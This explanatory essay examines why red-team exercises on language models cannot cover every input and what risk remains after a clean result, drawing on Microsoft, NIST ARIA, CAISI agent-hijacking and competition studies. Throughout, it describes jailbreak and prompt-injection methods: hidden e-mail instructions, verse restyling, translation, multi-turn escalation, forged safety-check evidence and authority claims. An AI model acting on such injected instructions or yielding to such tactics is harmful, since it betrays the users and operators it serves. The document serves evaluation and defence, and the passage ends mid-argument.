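# Why a red-team exercise cannot cover every input to a language model, and what risk remains afterwards

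## What a red-team exercise does and what its result claims

A language model is a computer system that produces a reply to whatever text it receives. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents, write code or hold a conversation. The input text is called the prompt. It includes the user's last message, earlier turns of the conversation, and any document or web page that the surrounding software gives the model.

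Developers don't want their systems to comply with every request, so they add guardrails. A guardrail is a rule, filter or trained refusal meant to keep the system within its operator's policy. For example, a system may be trained to refuse to explain how to make a poison. Developers now combine guardrails at several stages, from training through to monitoring after release, which the International AI Safety Report (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

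A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a system to do what its guardrails should prevent. A prompt injection puts hostile instructions in material that the system reads, so the user may never see them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises e-mail. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant passes a malicious link to the user.

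In a red-team exercise, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make an AI system fail within a limited time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-team exercise held until then.

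### How an exercise runs

A red team first has to decide which harms to look for. Bullwinkel and her co-authors work in Microsoft's AI red team, which had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. They advise starting from the real-world damage that could occur and working backwards to the attacks that might cause it. The team can narrow the list by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read disguised text hardly needs testing with it. A model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a short story.

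The choice of what to look for limits what a red-team exercise can show. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods and found thirteen dimensions along which the instructions differ. Under some instructions, testers try to make the AI behave badly in any way they like, while under others they target a single risk area divided into subcategories. To measure the effect of the instructions, the researchers rewrote them while keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. They launched 22,500 attacks on five models, of which 20,812 gave usable replies. Naming a different risk area changed the odds of eliciting harm by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and switching the target model changed them by a factor of about 1.31. So the choice of what to look for mattered nearly as much as the choice of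 which system to attack, at least for these five models and three risk areas. The researchers conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms not named in its instructions.

Red-team exercises also differ in who does the testing and how long they have. The survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public cases, including exercises on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The testers were selected experts, crowdworkers or conference visitors, or other language models. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while red-teaming in two of the cases reportedly lasted six to seven months before release. The time available affects what a team finds. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and harms that take longer to reach may have gone untested.

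The organisers also fix a configuration: the model version, the operator's standing instructions, the sampling settings, the tools and data sources the model can use, and the guardrails around it. Sampling settings control how much chance enters into the choice of words, so a model can refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt later. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, most exercises examine a model in isolation from the larger product. Microsoft's experience suggests that attacks that work on a bare model may fail against the product built on it, and that a team that ignores the product's other components will probably miss weaknesses in them. Results can also depend on the form of the input. One model that Microsoft tested usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when the same kind of request was inside an image.

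Testers work mostly by trial and error, sending a prompt, reading the reply, then changing something and trying again. Programs can do the same at scale, with one model writing attacks and another scoring the replies. Microsoft built a toolkit for this when it had too many products to test entirely by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple techniques often work as well as, and sometimes better than, attacks that require heavy computation and access to a model's internals.

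A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides from each reply whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts the judge counts as successes. It differs from the harm rate, which is the probability that a single prompt, drawn in a stated way, produces a harmful output. Testers pick prompts they expect to work, so their success rate cannot be used to estimate the harm rate among ordinary users.

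Even as a measure of attacks, a success rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how many tries each request gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first figure was based on the best of 392 replies per request, and the second on a single reply. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so the comparison could not establish which method was better.

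Judges also make mistakes. Write α for the true success probability, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate, α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies, so the measured rate is 0.60. On the other, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, so the measured rate is 0.46. The systems are equally vulnerable, and their measured rates differ only because the judge makes different errors on each. Microsoft's testers found automated judges adequate for detecting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less reliable in medicine,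 cybersecurity and weapons-related fields, where they used specialists.

Fixing the risks that a red team finds is a separate job. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams work out the remedies. According to CSET, red-teaming attempts to measure security and does not improve it. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has not introduced a new problem. Microsoft repeated this process for its Phi-3 models over several rounds of attack and repair.

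Reporting looks like the weakest part of red-teaming practice. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what to disclose. Only three of the six cases came with public examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one with the full set of 38,961 attacks. None fully reported what the exercise cost. All six found problematic behaviour, but none ended in a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that invoking red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

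That criticism is aimed more at what companies and policymakers promise about red-teaming than at the practice itself. In all six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The evidence is thin, since it comes from six publicly documented exercises and doesn't cover what companies do privately. As a remedy, the survey offers a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise: which version the team will test, against what threat, with what resources, who will see the report, and who is responsible for the repairs.

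### How it differs from a benchmark and from a penetration test

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the replies, so anyone can run it on ten models and rank them. A red-team exercise does not allow such a ranking because its testers change their approach according to what they see, but it can find kinds of harm that nobody had thought to put on a list. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that, as models became more persuasive, the team built a mock telephone scam to find out how a criminal might use one. Such findings can later become benchmark items.

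If the list of prompts is fixed, any errors its compilers made also stay in it. Chouldechova and colleagues checked a widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, looking closely at the ten on political activity. Only one clearly asked for something the relevant company policy prohibited; seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Yet a model that answered all ten would have scored as very unsafe.

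In penetration testing, a practice from ordinary computer security, specialists try to break into a system and typically find a flaw in a specific part of it. Microsoft's team found an outdated component in a video-processing product that let an attacker reach internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A prompt that draws out a harmful reply is harder to deal with. Testers may not know how often it works, why it works, or which similar prompts would also work, and people may disagree about whether the reply was harmful. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues classified in 2024, 69 dealt only with harms of this disputed kind, such as hate speech.

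Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, written for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, treat AI red-teaming as a branch of ordinary software testing. They define it as evaluation by a third party, which would exclude most of what companies do in-house. They point out that conventional software can be erratic too. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, killed several patients through a timing error of a kind that is often hard to reproduce. In 2021, changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of a machine running a popular web server. These examples show that unpredictability is not new to AI and that software testers have decades of relevant experience. A practical difference remains, though, because engineers who had found the web-server flaw could correct the code that caused it, while a jailbreak usually has no such line of code to correct.

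### What each result proves

If a tester finds a prompt that makes the system break its policy, and a colleague repeats it and gets the same kind of reply, the system has at least one failure, however well it behaves on other prompts. Weeks of attacks may instead produce a clean result, meaning that the testers found no failure. People would like to conclude from this that the system will follow its policy on every prompt it might receive, but the testers have evidence only about the prompts they sent. CSET therefore recommends reading a red-team result as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", and observes that people often take it for a guarantee.

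The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point about conventional programs in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". He based this on a calculation about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

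The circuit would perform almost none of its possible multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody could tell in advance which ones it would perform. Testers could check only a negligible sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases. *Structured programming*, a working paper from August 1969, contains the same sentence and gives the same reason, that there are too many possible inputs to demonstrate correctness by sampling.

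Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark about testing is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying each one. Dijkstra probably wouldn't have objected, since the multiplier in his example also had finitely many inputs. He was describing what testers can do in practice when they treat a mechanism as a black box, and his solution was to reason from the program's internal structure. Most red-teamers work with the model as a black box. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024, testers usually reached the model through an interface that takes prompts and returns replies.

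Both sides of this asymmetry depend on the judge's accuracy. A reported failure is proof only if the judge's verdict was right. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, which has a distinctive way of responding safely that two automated judges often classified as harmful. The opposite error does more damage here, because a judge that misses harmful replies can produce a clean result from a test in which the system failed. A clean result therefore means, strictly, that the judge flagged no failure among the replies it checked. It is still some evidence, and how much depends on how the testers chose their prompts.

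### The argument in four premises

The argument that a clean result does not prove safety has four premises and uses two technical terms. The input space is the set of all prompts that a system can accept. Coverage is the share of a stated set of inputs, harms, techniques or users that a test has examined, so a coverage figure is meaningless unless the set is specified.

1. Most of the input space goes untested.
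2. The prompts that the testers try need not represent the ones they leave out.
3. After the exercise the system changes, and so do the people attacking it.
4. The testers examined one configuration, and the system may run in others.

The first premise would not be enough without the second. Pollsters can learn something about millions of people by questioning a thousand, because they choose the thousand to be representative. The third and fourth premises do not depend on the first two, because they would apply even to a team that had somehow tried every prompt on the day of the test.

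If the premises hold, a clean result still leaves a residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and after the developer has addressed any failures the testers found. The exercise alone does not measure how large that risk is.

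## What NIST says about relying on red-teaming

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and voluntary technical guidelines. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, written by a group of NIST staff and associates (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 20 December 2024), states in section 3.1 that red-teaming "cannot–on its own–provide a complete picture of the AI risk surface", or of the technology's positive impacts. "Risk surface" seems to mean the whole range of ways in which a system could do harm.

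Schwartz and colleagues argue that because red-teaming is adversarial, it reveals which failures someone can provoke, but much less about what happens in ordinary use. They complain that evaluators have too little evidence of which harms actually occur, and to whom. They don't base this argument on the number of possible prompts. A page later, they write that a prompt might have an infinite set of acceptable answers, but they don't connect this to red-teaming. They also acknowledge that a well-designed red-teaming exercise can offer more control over the conditions under which a harm arises.

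NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), a short overview of the same programme, had made much the same point seven months earlier. It said that red-teaming "cannot provide direct insights" into whether harmful behaviour occurs when people use a system normally, and that fixed tests of a model have the same weakness.

NIST's objection would apply even if a red team had tried every prompt and listed all those that produce a harmful reply, and in this respect it goes further than the argument about untested prompts. NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences are. From the list alone, the team would not know how many people will send those prompts, or whether they will believe the replies and act on them. The objection is weaker for a developer who only wants to know whether a determined attacker can succeed, and NIST's later experiments on AI agents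 are more relevant to that question.

Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) write in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that red-teaming can also reveal failures that arise in normal use, such as a user coming across toxic or invented content. NIST's own guidance includes exercises in which the testers are members of the public who are expected to use the product. This probably does not change the conclusion, because public testers may still receive instructions and tasks that make harmful replies more likely, and so may encounter harm at a different rate from ordinary users.

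### How much authority the statement has

It would be wrong to cite the sentence about red-teaming as a NIST rule, because NIST's documents do not all carry equal weight and this one is the design document of a research programme. In it, Schwartz and colleagues explain that NIST's evaluations do not set thresholds for outside organisations or recommend one technique as the best for a given purpose. The pilot plan also has a disclaimer that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily NIST's official policy.

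The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is the nearest thing to official advice. It is a voluntary volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) on systems that produce text, images and other content. In Appendix A, NIST warns that current tests before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting in which people will use the system. It adds that jailbreaking tests may not systematically assess validity or reliability, meaning roughly whether a system does its intended job correctly and consistently. Laboratory results may also not carry over to real use, partly because replies are sensitive to the wording of a prompt and people use these systems in many different settings.

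In the same appendix, NIST describes red-teaming as a structured exercise to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. The team may consist of members of the public, subject experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with an AI system. NIST suggests that combining experts with the public may widen coverage of the attack surface, and that people may be better at eliciting some harms and AI systems at eliciting others. The quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise. NIST also wants organisations to analyse the results further before using them in decisions about policy or risk.

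These passages support most of the paraphrase. They show that NIST considers red-teaming useful, but thinks its results depend on who does it and need interpretation. NIST does not state outright in the appendix that red-teaming alone is insufficient, but lists it there as one source of feedback alongside field tests, focus groups and surveys. The profile's bibliography includes the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, who argued for a wider range of evaluations, so its drafters knew of the criticism.

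Articles by individual NIST scientists are not agency guidance, even when NIST publicizes them. In 2026, for example, Apostol Vassilev argued in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*. Whether that claim holds depends on the proof in his article.

NIST makes a fairly modest claim when it says that red-teaming "alone" is not enough. It includes red-teaming in its guidance and requires it for every application that enters its own evaluation programme, so one can't fairly cite the agency as an opponent of the practice. The claim also doesn't imply that red-teaming is enough when combined with other tests. Schwartz and colleagues hope that several kinds of test together will give a comprehensive view, but they write that their programme does not try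 to model every possible risk in advance.

### What ARIA's three kinds of test can see

NIST launched its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme in spring 2024 to find out what happens when people use AI applications under realistic but controlled conditions. Each application goes through model testing, red-teaming and field testing.

In the pilot's "TV Spoilers" scenario, the application must discuss a television series without revealing anything that happens after a given episode. NIST chose spoilers as a harmless stand-in for information that a system ought to protect, such as private data or details of dangerous biological materials. NIST counts both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as failures, so an application that refused to discuss television at all would fail even though it never leaked a spoiler.

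In model testing, evaluators send the application a fixed script of prompts. The script for the spoiler scenario has three prompts about the series *Friends*. The first asks for the plot but rules out anything after a named episode in season 4. The test checks whether the application can do what its developer claims and whether its guardrails work in response to direct requests. Like a benchmark, it is easy to repeat and run at scale, but it cannot show what real people would ask or how they would interpret the answers.

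Red-teamers work without a script and try to extract the spoilers or make the application withhold harmless information. This can show the conditions under which the guardrails fail or hold. Afterwards, they report how many attacks they tried, how many worked, and how obvious the failures were. NIST also asks whether they came across harmful output outside the assigned scenario, which is useful to know because instructions strongly influence what a red team finds.

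Field testers use the application for an ordinary purpose, such as learning about a series they have not seen. They then fill in a questionnaire about whether the information was accurate and helpful, whether they noticed any spoilers, and whether they still intend to watch. Only field testing gives direct evidence of how often a problem arises in normal use and how it affects people. But these testers will rarely attempt an elaborate jailbreak, so a field test could easily miss a weakness that an attacker would find within an hour.

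NIST tries to keep the results of its three kinds of test comparable. Red-teamers and field testers work through a single interface that hides which application they are using. Trained annotators judge all the conversations by the same criteria, without being told which kind of test each came from. Schwartz and colleagues admit that this blinding is imperfect, because an attack is often easy to recognise from the conversation.

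### The ARIA pilot

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues described the pilot in a report that NIST (2025) published in November. Five organisations submitted seven applications. Besides the spoiler scenario, the pilot included a meal planner, which had to respect the user's diet and allergies, and a travel planner called Pathfinder, which had to avoid inventing facts. The model-testing script had 16 prompts across the three scenarios. Across all the tests, seven annotators made 1,582 sets of judgements on 508 conversations.

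Annotators found it hard to decide whether an application had failed, even with such mild subject matter. Before a separate, calibrated round, they considered whether a guardrail had been violated in 741 judgements. They recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one, and could not tell in the other 111 (15%). These counts combine scripted, hostile and ordinary conversations, so they are not an attack success rate.

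For three example applications, NIST also calculated scores from 0 to 10 for problems of validity and reliability. A higher score means more risk.

| Example application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each did a different task. Comparing the tests within one row is more informative. Each application did worst in a different kind of test. The meal planner's red-team score alone would have suggested much less risk than the eight scripted prompts did.

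The TV guide's field-testing score of 4.29 is the average of 3.58 from the annotators and 5.00 from the field testers' questionnaires. The annotators rated its red-team conversations slightly worse, at 3.75. The field testers raised the field score by giving the application middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, although they gave it the best possible mark for not revealing spoilers. The field test therefore picked up users' limited satisfaction, which is a different kind of failure from the leaks that a red team mostly looks for.

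This evidence is still limited because it comes from three examples in a small pilot, and the scores measure validity and reliability, not resistance to attack. NIST is still working on how to carry measurement uncertainty through the calculation, so it is hard to know whether the gap between 2.36 and 2.88 for the travel planner is meaningful. The scores for different tests also draw on different evidence, because scripted tests have no questionnaire. NIST has not yet established how well television spoilers work as a proxy for dangerous information.

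The pilot illustrates why NIST is wary of summarising an AI system in one figure. Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's Information Access Division, said in an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often insufficient. He sees red-teaming as a way to discover unanticipated effects, which later evaluations can measure. ARIA does not certify applications as safe.

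### The agent-hijacking experiment

NIST's evidence about determined attackers comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The public record for the centre's test code, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, still has the old name. In a January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, NIST used the current name and cited the centre's research as demonstrating the risks of agent hijacking.

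An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading a person's e-mail and sending replies. Agent hijacking is prompt injection against such a system. It works because current agents usually receive the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside material as one combined input.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of an agent that ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test set from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent encounters a hidden malicious instruction while doing a legitimate task, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. The model had ranked among the most resistant in AgentDojo's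 results.

The strongest attack already in the test set succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-team exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to devise new attacks for this model. The team developed them on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on held-back office tasks. The result therefore could not come simply from tailoring an attack to the tasks used to measure it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had not designed them for those.

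The 11% figure accurately measured an old attack, but it was a very poor guide to what a capable attacker could do, since attackers can study a new model and look for its particular weaknesses. The result arguably supports red-teaming, because a red team found what the fixed test set had missed. But the red team's own figure of 81% may also be too low, because nothing in the experiment rules out a better attack by another team with more time.

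CAISI also tested how much repeated attempts help an attacker, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per task to 80% with 25.

If every attack had the same 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, and the success rate would have risen to practically 100% instead of 80%. The 80% average therefore suggests that some attacks almost always failed and others succeeded quickly. Repetition makes a large difference for attacks in between, which work only some of the time, but an average from single attempts doesn't show how many of these there are.

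Averages can also hide how severe a failure is. In CAISI's tests, attempts to steal files had a low success rate, but a successful theft would do serious damage. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was easy, and also serious because the attacker could use the program to launch further attacks. CAISI therefore advises testers to look at each malicious task separately as well as at the overall rate.

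The experiment shows how much a measured attack success rate can vary when the attacks change and the system stays the same. Its percentages do not measure how often agents are hijacked in practice, because it used simulated environments and a single model that is now old, and every test assumed that the attacker had already placed text where the agent would read it.

### The red-teaming competition

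A later study used many more attackers and newer models. Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming competitions, invited the public to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against every model.

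Participants found far more successful attacks against some models than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. The results therefore gave users some basis for choosing between models, even though participants successfully attacked every one.

After the competition, the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models and in other scenarios. Some families of attack worked widely, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had succeeded against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold. So if testers try a library of old attacks on a new model, and the library comes mostly from weaker models, a clean result may show only that the new model resists attacks that worked on its predecessors. CAISI had found roughly this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

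The researchers gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute the full data behind the resulting paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). They are also preparing a new version with results from a further competition on more recent models. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own measurements. It still sees several problems, including how to efficiently cover "the enormous space of possible natural language attacks". NIST's centre thus names the size of the input space as a difficulty for testers, a point missing from the ARIA sentence.

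## Why testing cannot cover natural-language inputs

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a realistic size, and a tester considers only prompts of exactly 20 tokens, or roughly one sentence. Each position can hold any of the 10⁵ tokens, so the number of possible prompts is

(10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. A machine that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, or four in every 10⁷⁴.

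This count exaggerates the problem because most of these sequences are gibberish. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sensible prompts of 20 tokens, and the same machine would finish in about 3,200 years. But there would be 10⁵⁰ sensible prompts of 50 tokens, and people often paste whole documents into a conversation. Testers can't ignore the gibberish either, because some known attacks add strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader.

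### Why size alone proves little

A 64-bit adder is a circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers. It has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is nearly a trillion times as many as the imaginary machine could have tried. Engineers can still verify it completely. The simplest design is a chain of 64 identical stages. Each stage takes one digit from each number and a carry from the stage before, so it has only 2³ = 8 possible inputs. An engineer checks those eight cases and the wiring between the stages. If both are correct, the whole sum must be right, just as a child who can add single digits and carry can add numbers of any length.

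Software testers use a similar shortcut when they sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that a program handles alike. Suppose a railway website charges half price for passengers under 16. The tester tries 15 and 16, because programmers often put a boundary in the wrong place, and one or two other ages on each side. The tester can skip the remaining ages because the program compares the age with a single number, which anyone can confirm by reading the code. If the code contained a hidden exception for passengers aged 37, the grouping would be wrong and the test would probably miss the fault.

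The engineer can therefore safely leave most of the adder's inputs untested, because the few tested cases represent all the others. Nobody knows how to group a language model's prompts so that the tested ones represent the rest. Developers can inspect all of the model's billions of numerical weights, but they cannot yet work out from them which prompts the model will treat alike.

### How one request can get different answers

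Experiments with style, language and earlier conversation all suggest that a model that refuses a request in one wording may not refuse it in another. This makes it risky for testers to group prompts by meaning, though that is the natural way to group them.

Researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by writing requests as elaborate verse, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, reprinted from The New York Times. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, says that nearly any change of style can have this effect. The article gives no success rate for each system, so it is evidence that restyling can work, but not of how often. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which rewriting a single attempt to make GPT-4o leak data raised the success rate from 0% to as much as 100%.

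Translating a request can also change whether a model responds safely. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 75 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model, used as a judge, flagged none of the 75 English replies as unsafe, but flagged 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%), with at least five in each language. The gap is unlikely to be chance, although Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are five translations of the same 75. No speaker of the languages checked the judge's verdicts, and the tested model is small and no longer recent. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof.

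The same request can be harmful from one person and legitimate from another. The Times article describes how the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by presenting the attack as an authorised test. Refusing such requests might also stop people who really are testing their own networks, so a red-teamer who sees only the text cannot always tell what the right reply would have been.

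Earlier turns of a conversation matter as well. In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one prompt and the judge scores the reply. In a multi-turn test, the attacker keeps talking and adapts to the answers. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared the two for Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. They sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 closed models and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the whole group. Single-turn attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Five of the models show how much the order can change:

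| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

A buyer comparing GPT-5.4 with Nova 2 Lite would think GPT-5.4 much safer from the single-turn results and much less safe from the multi-turn results. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two tests. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in the multi-turn test, so the single-turn rate is not a minimum for the multi-turn rate. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that in an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates.

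The size of these gaps is hard to interpret. Conley and Chang tested models without a product's filters and chose prompts for their difficulty, so the rates don't estimate how often failures occur in real use. An attacker in a conversation also gets more chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that one multi-turn method may beat another through better prompts, better decisions about when to change direction, or simply a larger search budget. *MultiBreak* (2026) gives a closer comparison by testing conversations against single prompts with the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, the rate rose with the number of turns, and some prompts that looked harmless alone became effective within a conversation. Some of this may have little to do with safety training. *TurnWise* (2026) measures ordinary conversational ability separately, because a model can answer worse in a conversation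 than when it gets the equivalent task in one prompt.

The cleanest way to test how much earlier messages matter is to keep the attacker's last message fixed and change only what came before it. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, did this with 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to trick an AI agent into making payments. He replayed them against 14 models, first sending only the last message of each attack and then the whole sequence. At the policy levels that allowed some recipients and forbade others, one family of attacks led to a forbidden payment in 1 of 2,184 trials with the last message alone, and in 112 of 2,183 with the full sequence. In all the other families combined, the count rose from 9 to 18. Nearly all of the difference came from attackers who had forged evidence that a safety check had already taken place. A tester who saw only the last messages could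 hardly have predicted which kind of attack the earlier conversation would make far more dangerous. Uchibeke works for a company that makes a payment check for agents, which gives him a reason to stress the models' weaknesses, but he measured success by counting payments in a simulated bank, which did not require a judge's opinion.

### Four kinds of coverage

Testers who can't cover every prompt can try to cover something smaller, such as a list of harms. But good coverage of one kind doesn't guarantee good coverage of another.

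A hypothetical bank has customers who use its assistant in five languages. A red team sends 12,000 prompts, all in English, and divides them equally among the bank's six categories of harm. The team uses two techniques from a catalogue of 34.

| Set | What the team examined | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of 20 tokens | at most 12,000 of 10¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| Harm categories | 6 of 6 | 100% |
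| Attack techniques | 2 of 34 | 6% |
| Customers' languages | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The bank could truthfully announce that the exercise covered every category of harm, even though the team never tried prompts in Tagalog or a third attack technique. The 100% also means less than it seems to, because a category counts as covered after a single prompt, and the figure includes only the categories on the bank's own list, so a seventh kind of harm that nobody wrote down wouldn't lower it.

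Some researchers use the word "coverage" in a narrower way that can mislead. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define the coverage of a set of prompts A over k harm categories as

C(A) = (1/k) × (the number of categories j in which some prompt in A scores above τⱼ).

A detector scores each reply from 0 to 1 in each category, and τⱼ is the threshold for counting the reply as a failure in that category. A category therefore counts toward C(A) only if the testers made the model fail in it. If the model never failed, C(A) would be zero however hard they had looked. C(A) is a sensible target for an attacking program, which should find different kinds of failure instead of repeating one, but it doesn't measure what the testers tried.

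Damianakis and Psounis count techniques in the same way. Their attack program, AUTOPI, is built around a catalogue of prompt injections divided into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, it can either write an injection for every sub-technique and rework the ones that fail, or start from one attack known to work well and keep varying it. They tested both strategies against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that CAISI used, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. Varying the strong attack succeeded in 67.0% of the scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques. Working through the catalogue succeeded in only 42.9%, but used 31 techniques.

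A team that wanted a high attack success rate would choose the first strategy and miss many other attacks that work. Attack programs trained to succeed seem to end up using the same strategy. The most successful attacker in the comparison broke 84.1% of the scenarios, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Developers often train the next model on the successful attacks, so a collection built on one trick may teach the model to recognise only that trick.

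AUTOPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same catalogue that the researchers use to count techniques. They checked for this by drawing equal samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AUTOPI's catalogue sweep still led, averaging 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for the best rival, but by a much smaller margin than in the full count. Against the stronger Claude Haiku 5.5, the sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios and succeeded with nine techniques. The model may resist the other 25, or they may have gone uncounted because the program stops at its first success in each scenario.

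### How an omitted technique inflates a robustness score

An attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis use this to show why a test with gaps in it overstates robustness. Let C be the set of all classes of technique and S the classes that the test includes. Write R_c(f) for the share of scenarios in which the target f survives a best-effort attacker who may use only class c. If the test's robustness score is the lowest survival rate it finds, then

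min R_c(f) over the classes in S ≥ min R_c(f) over the classes in C.

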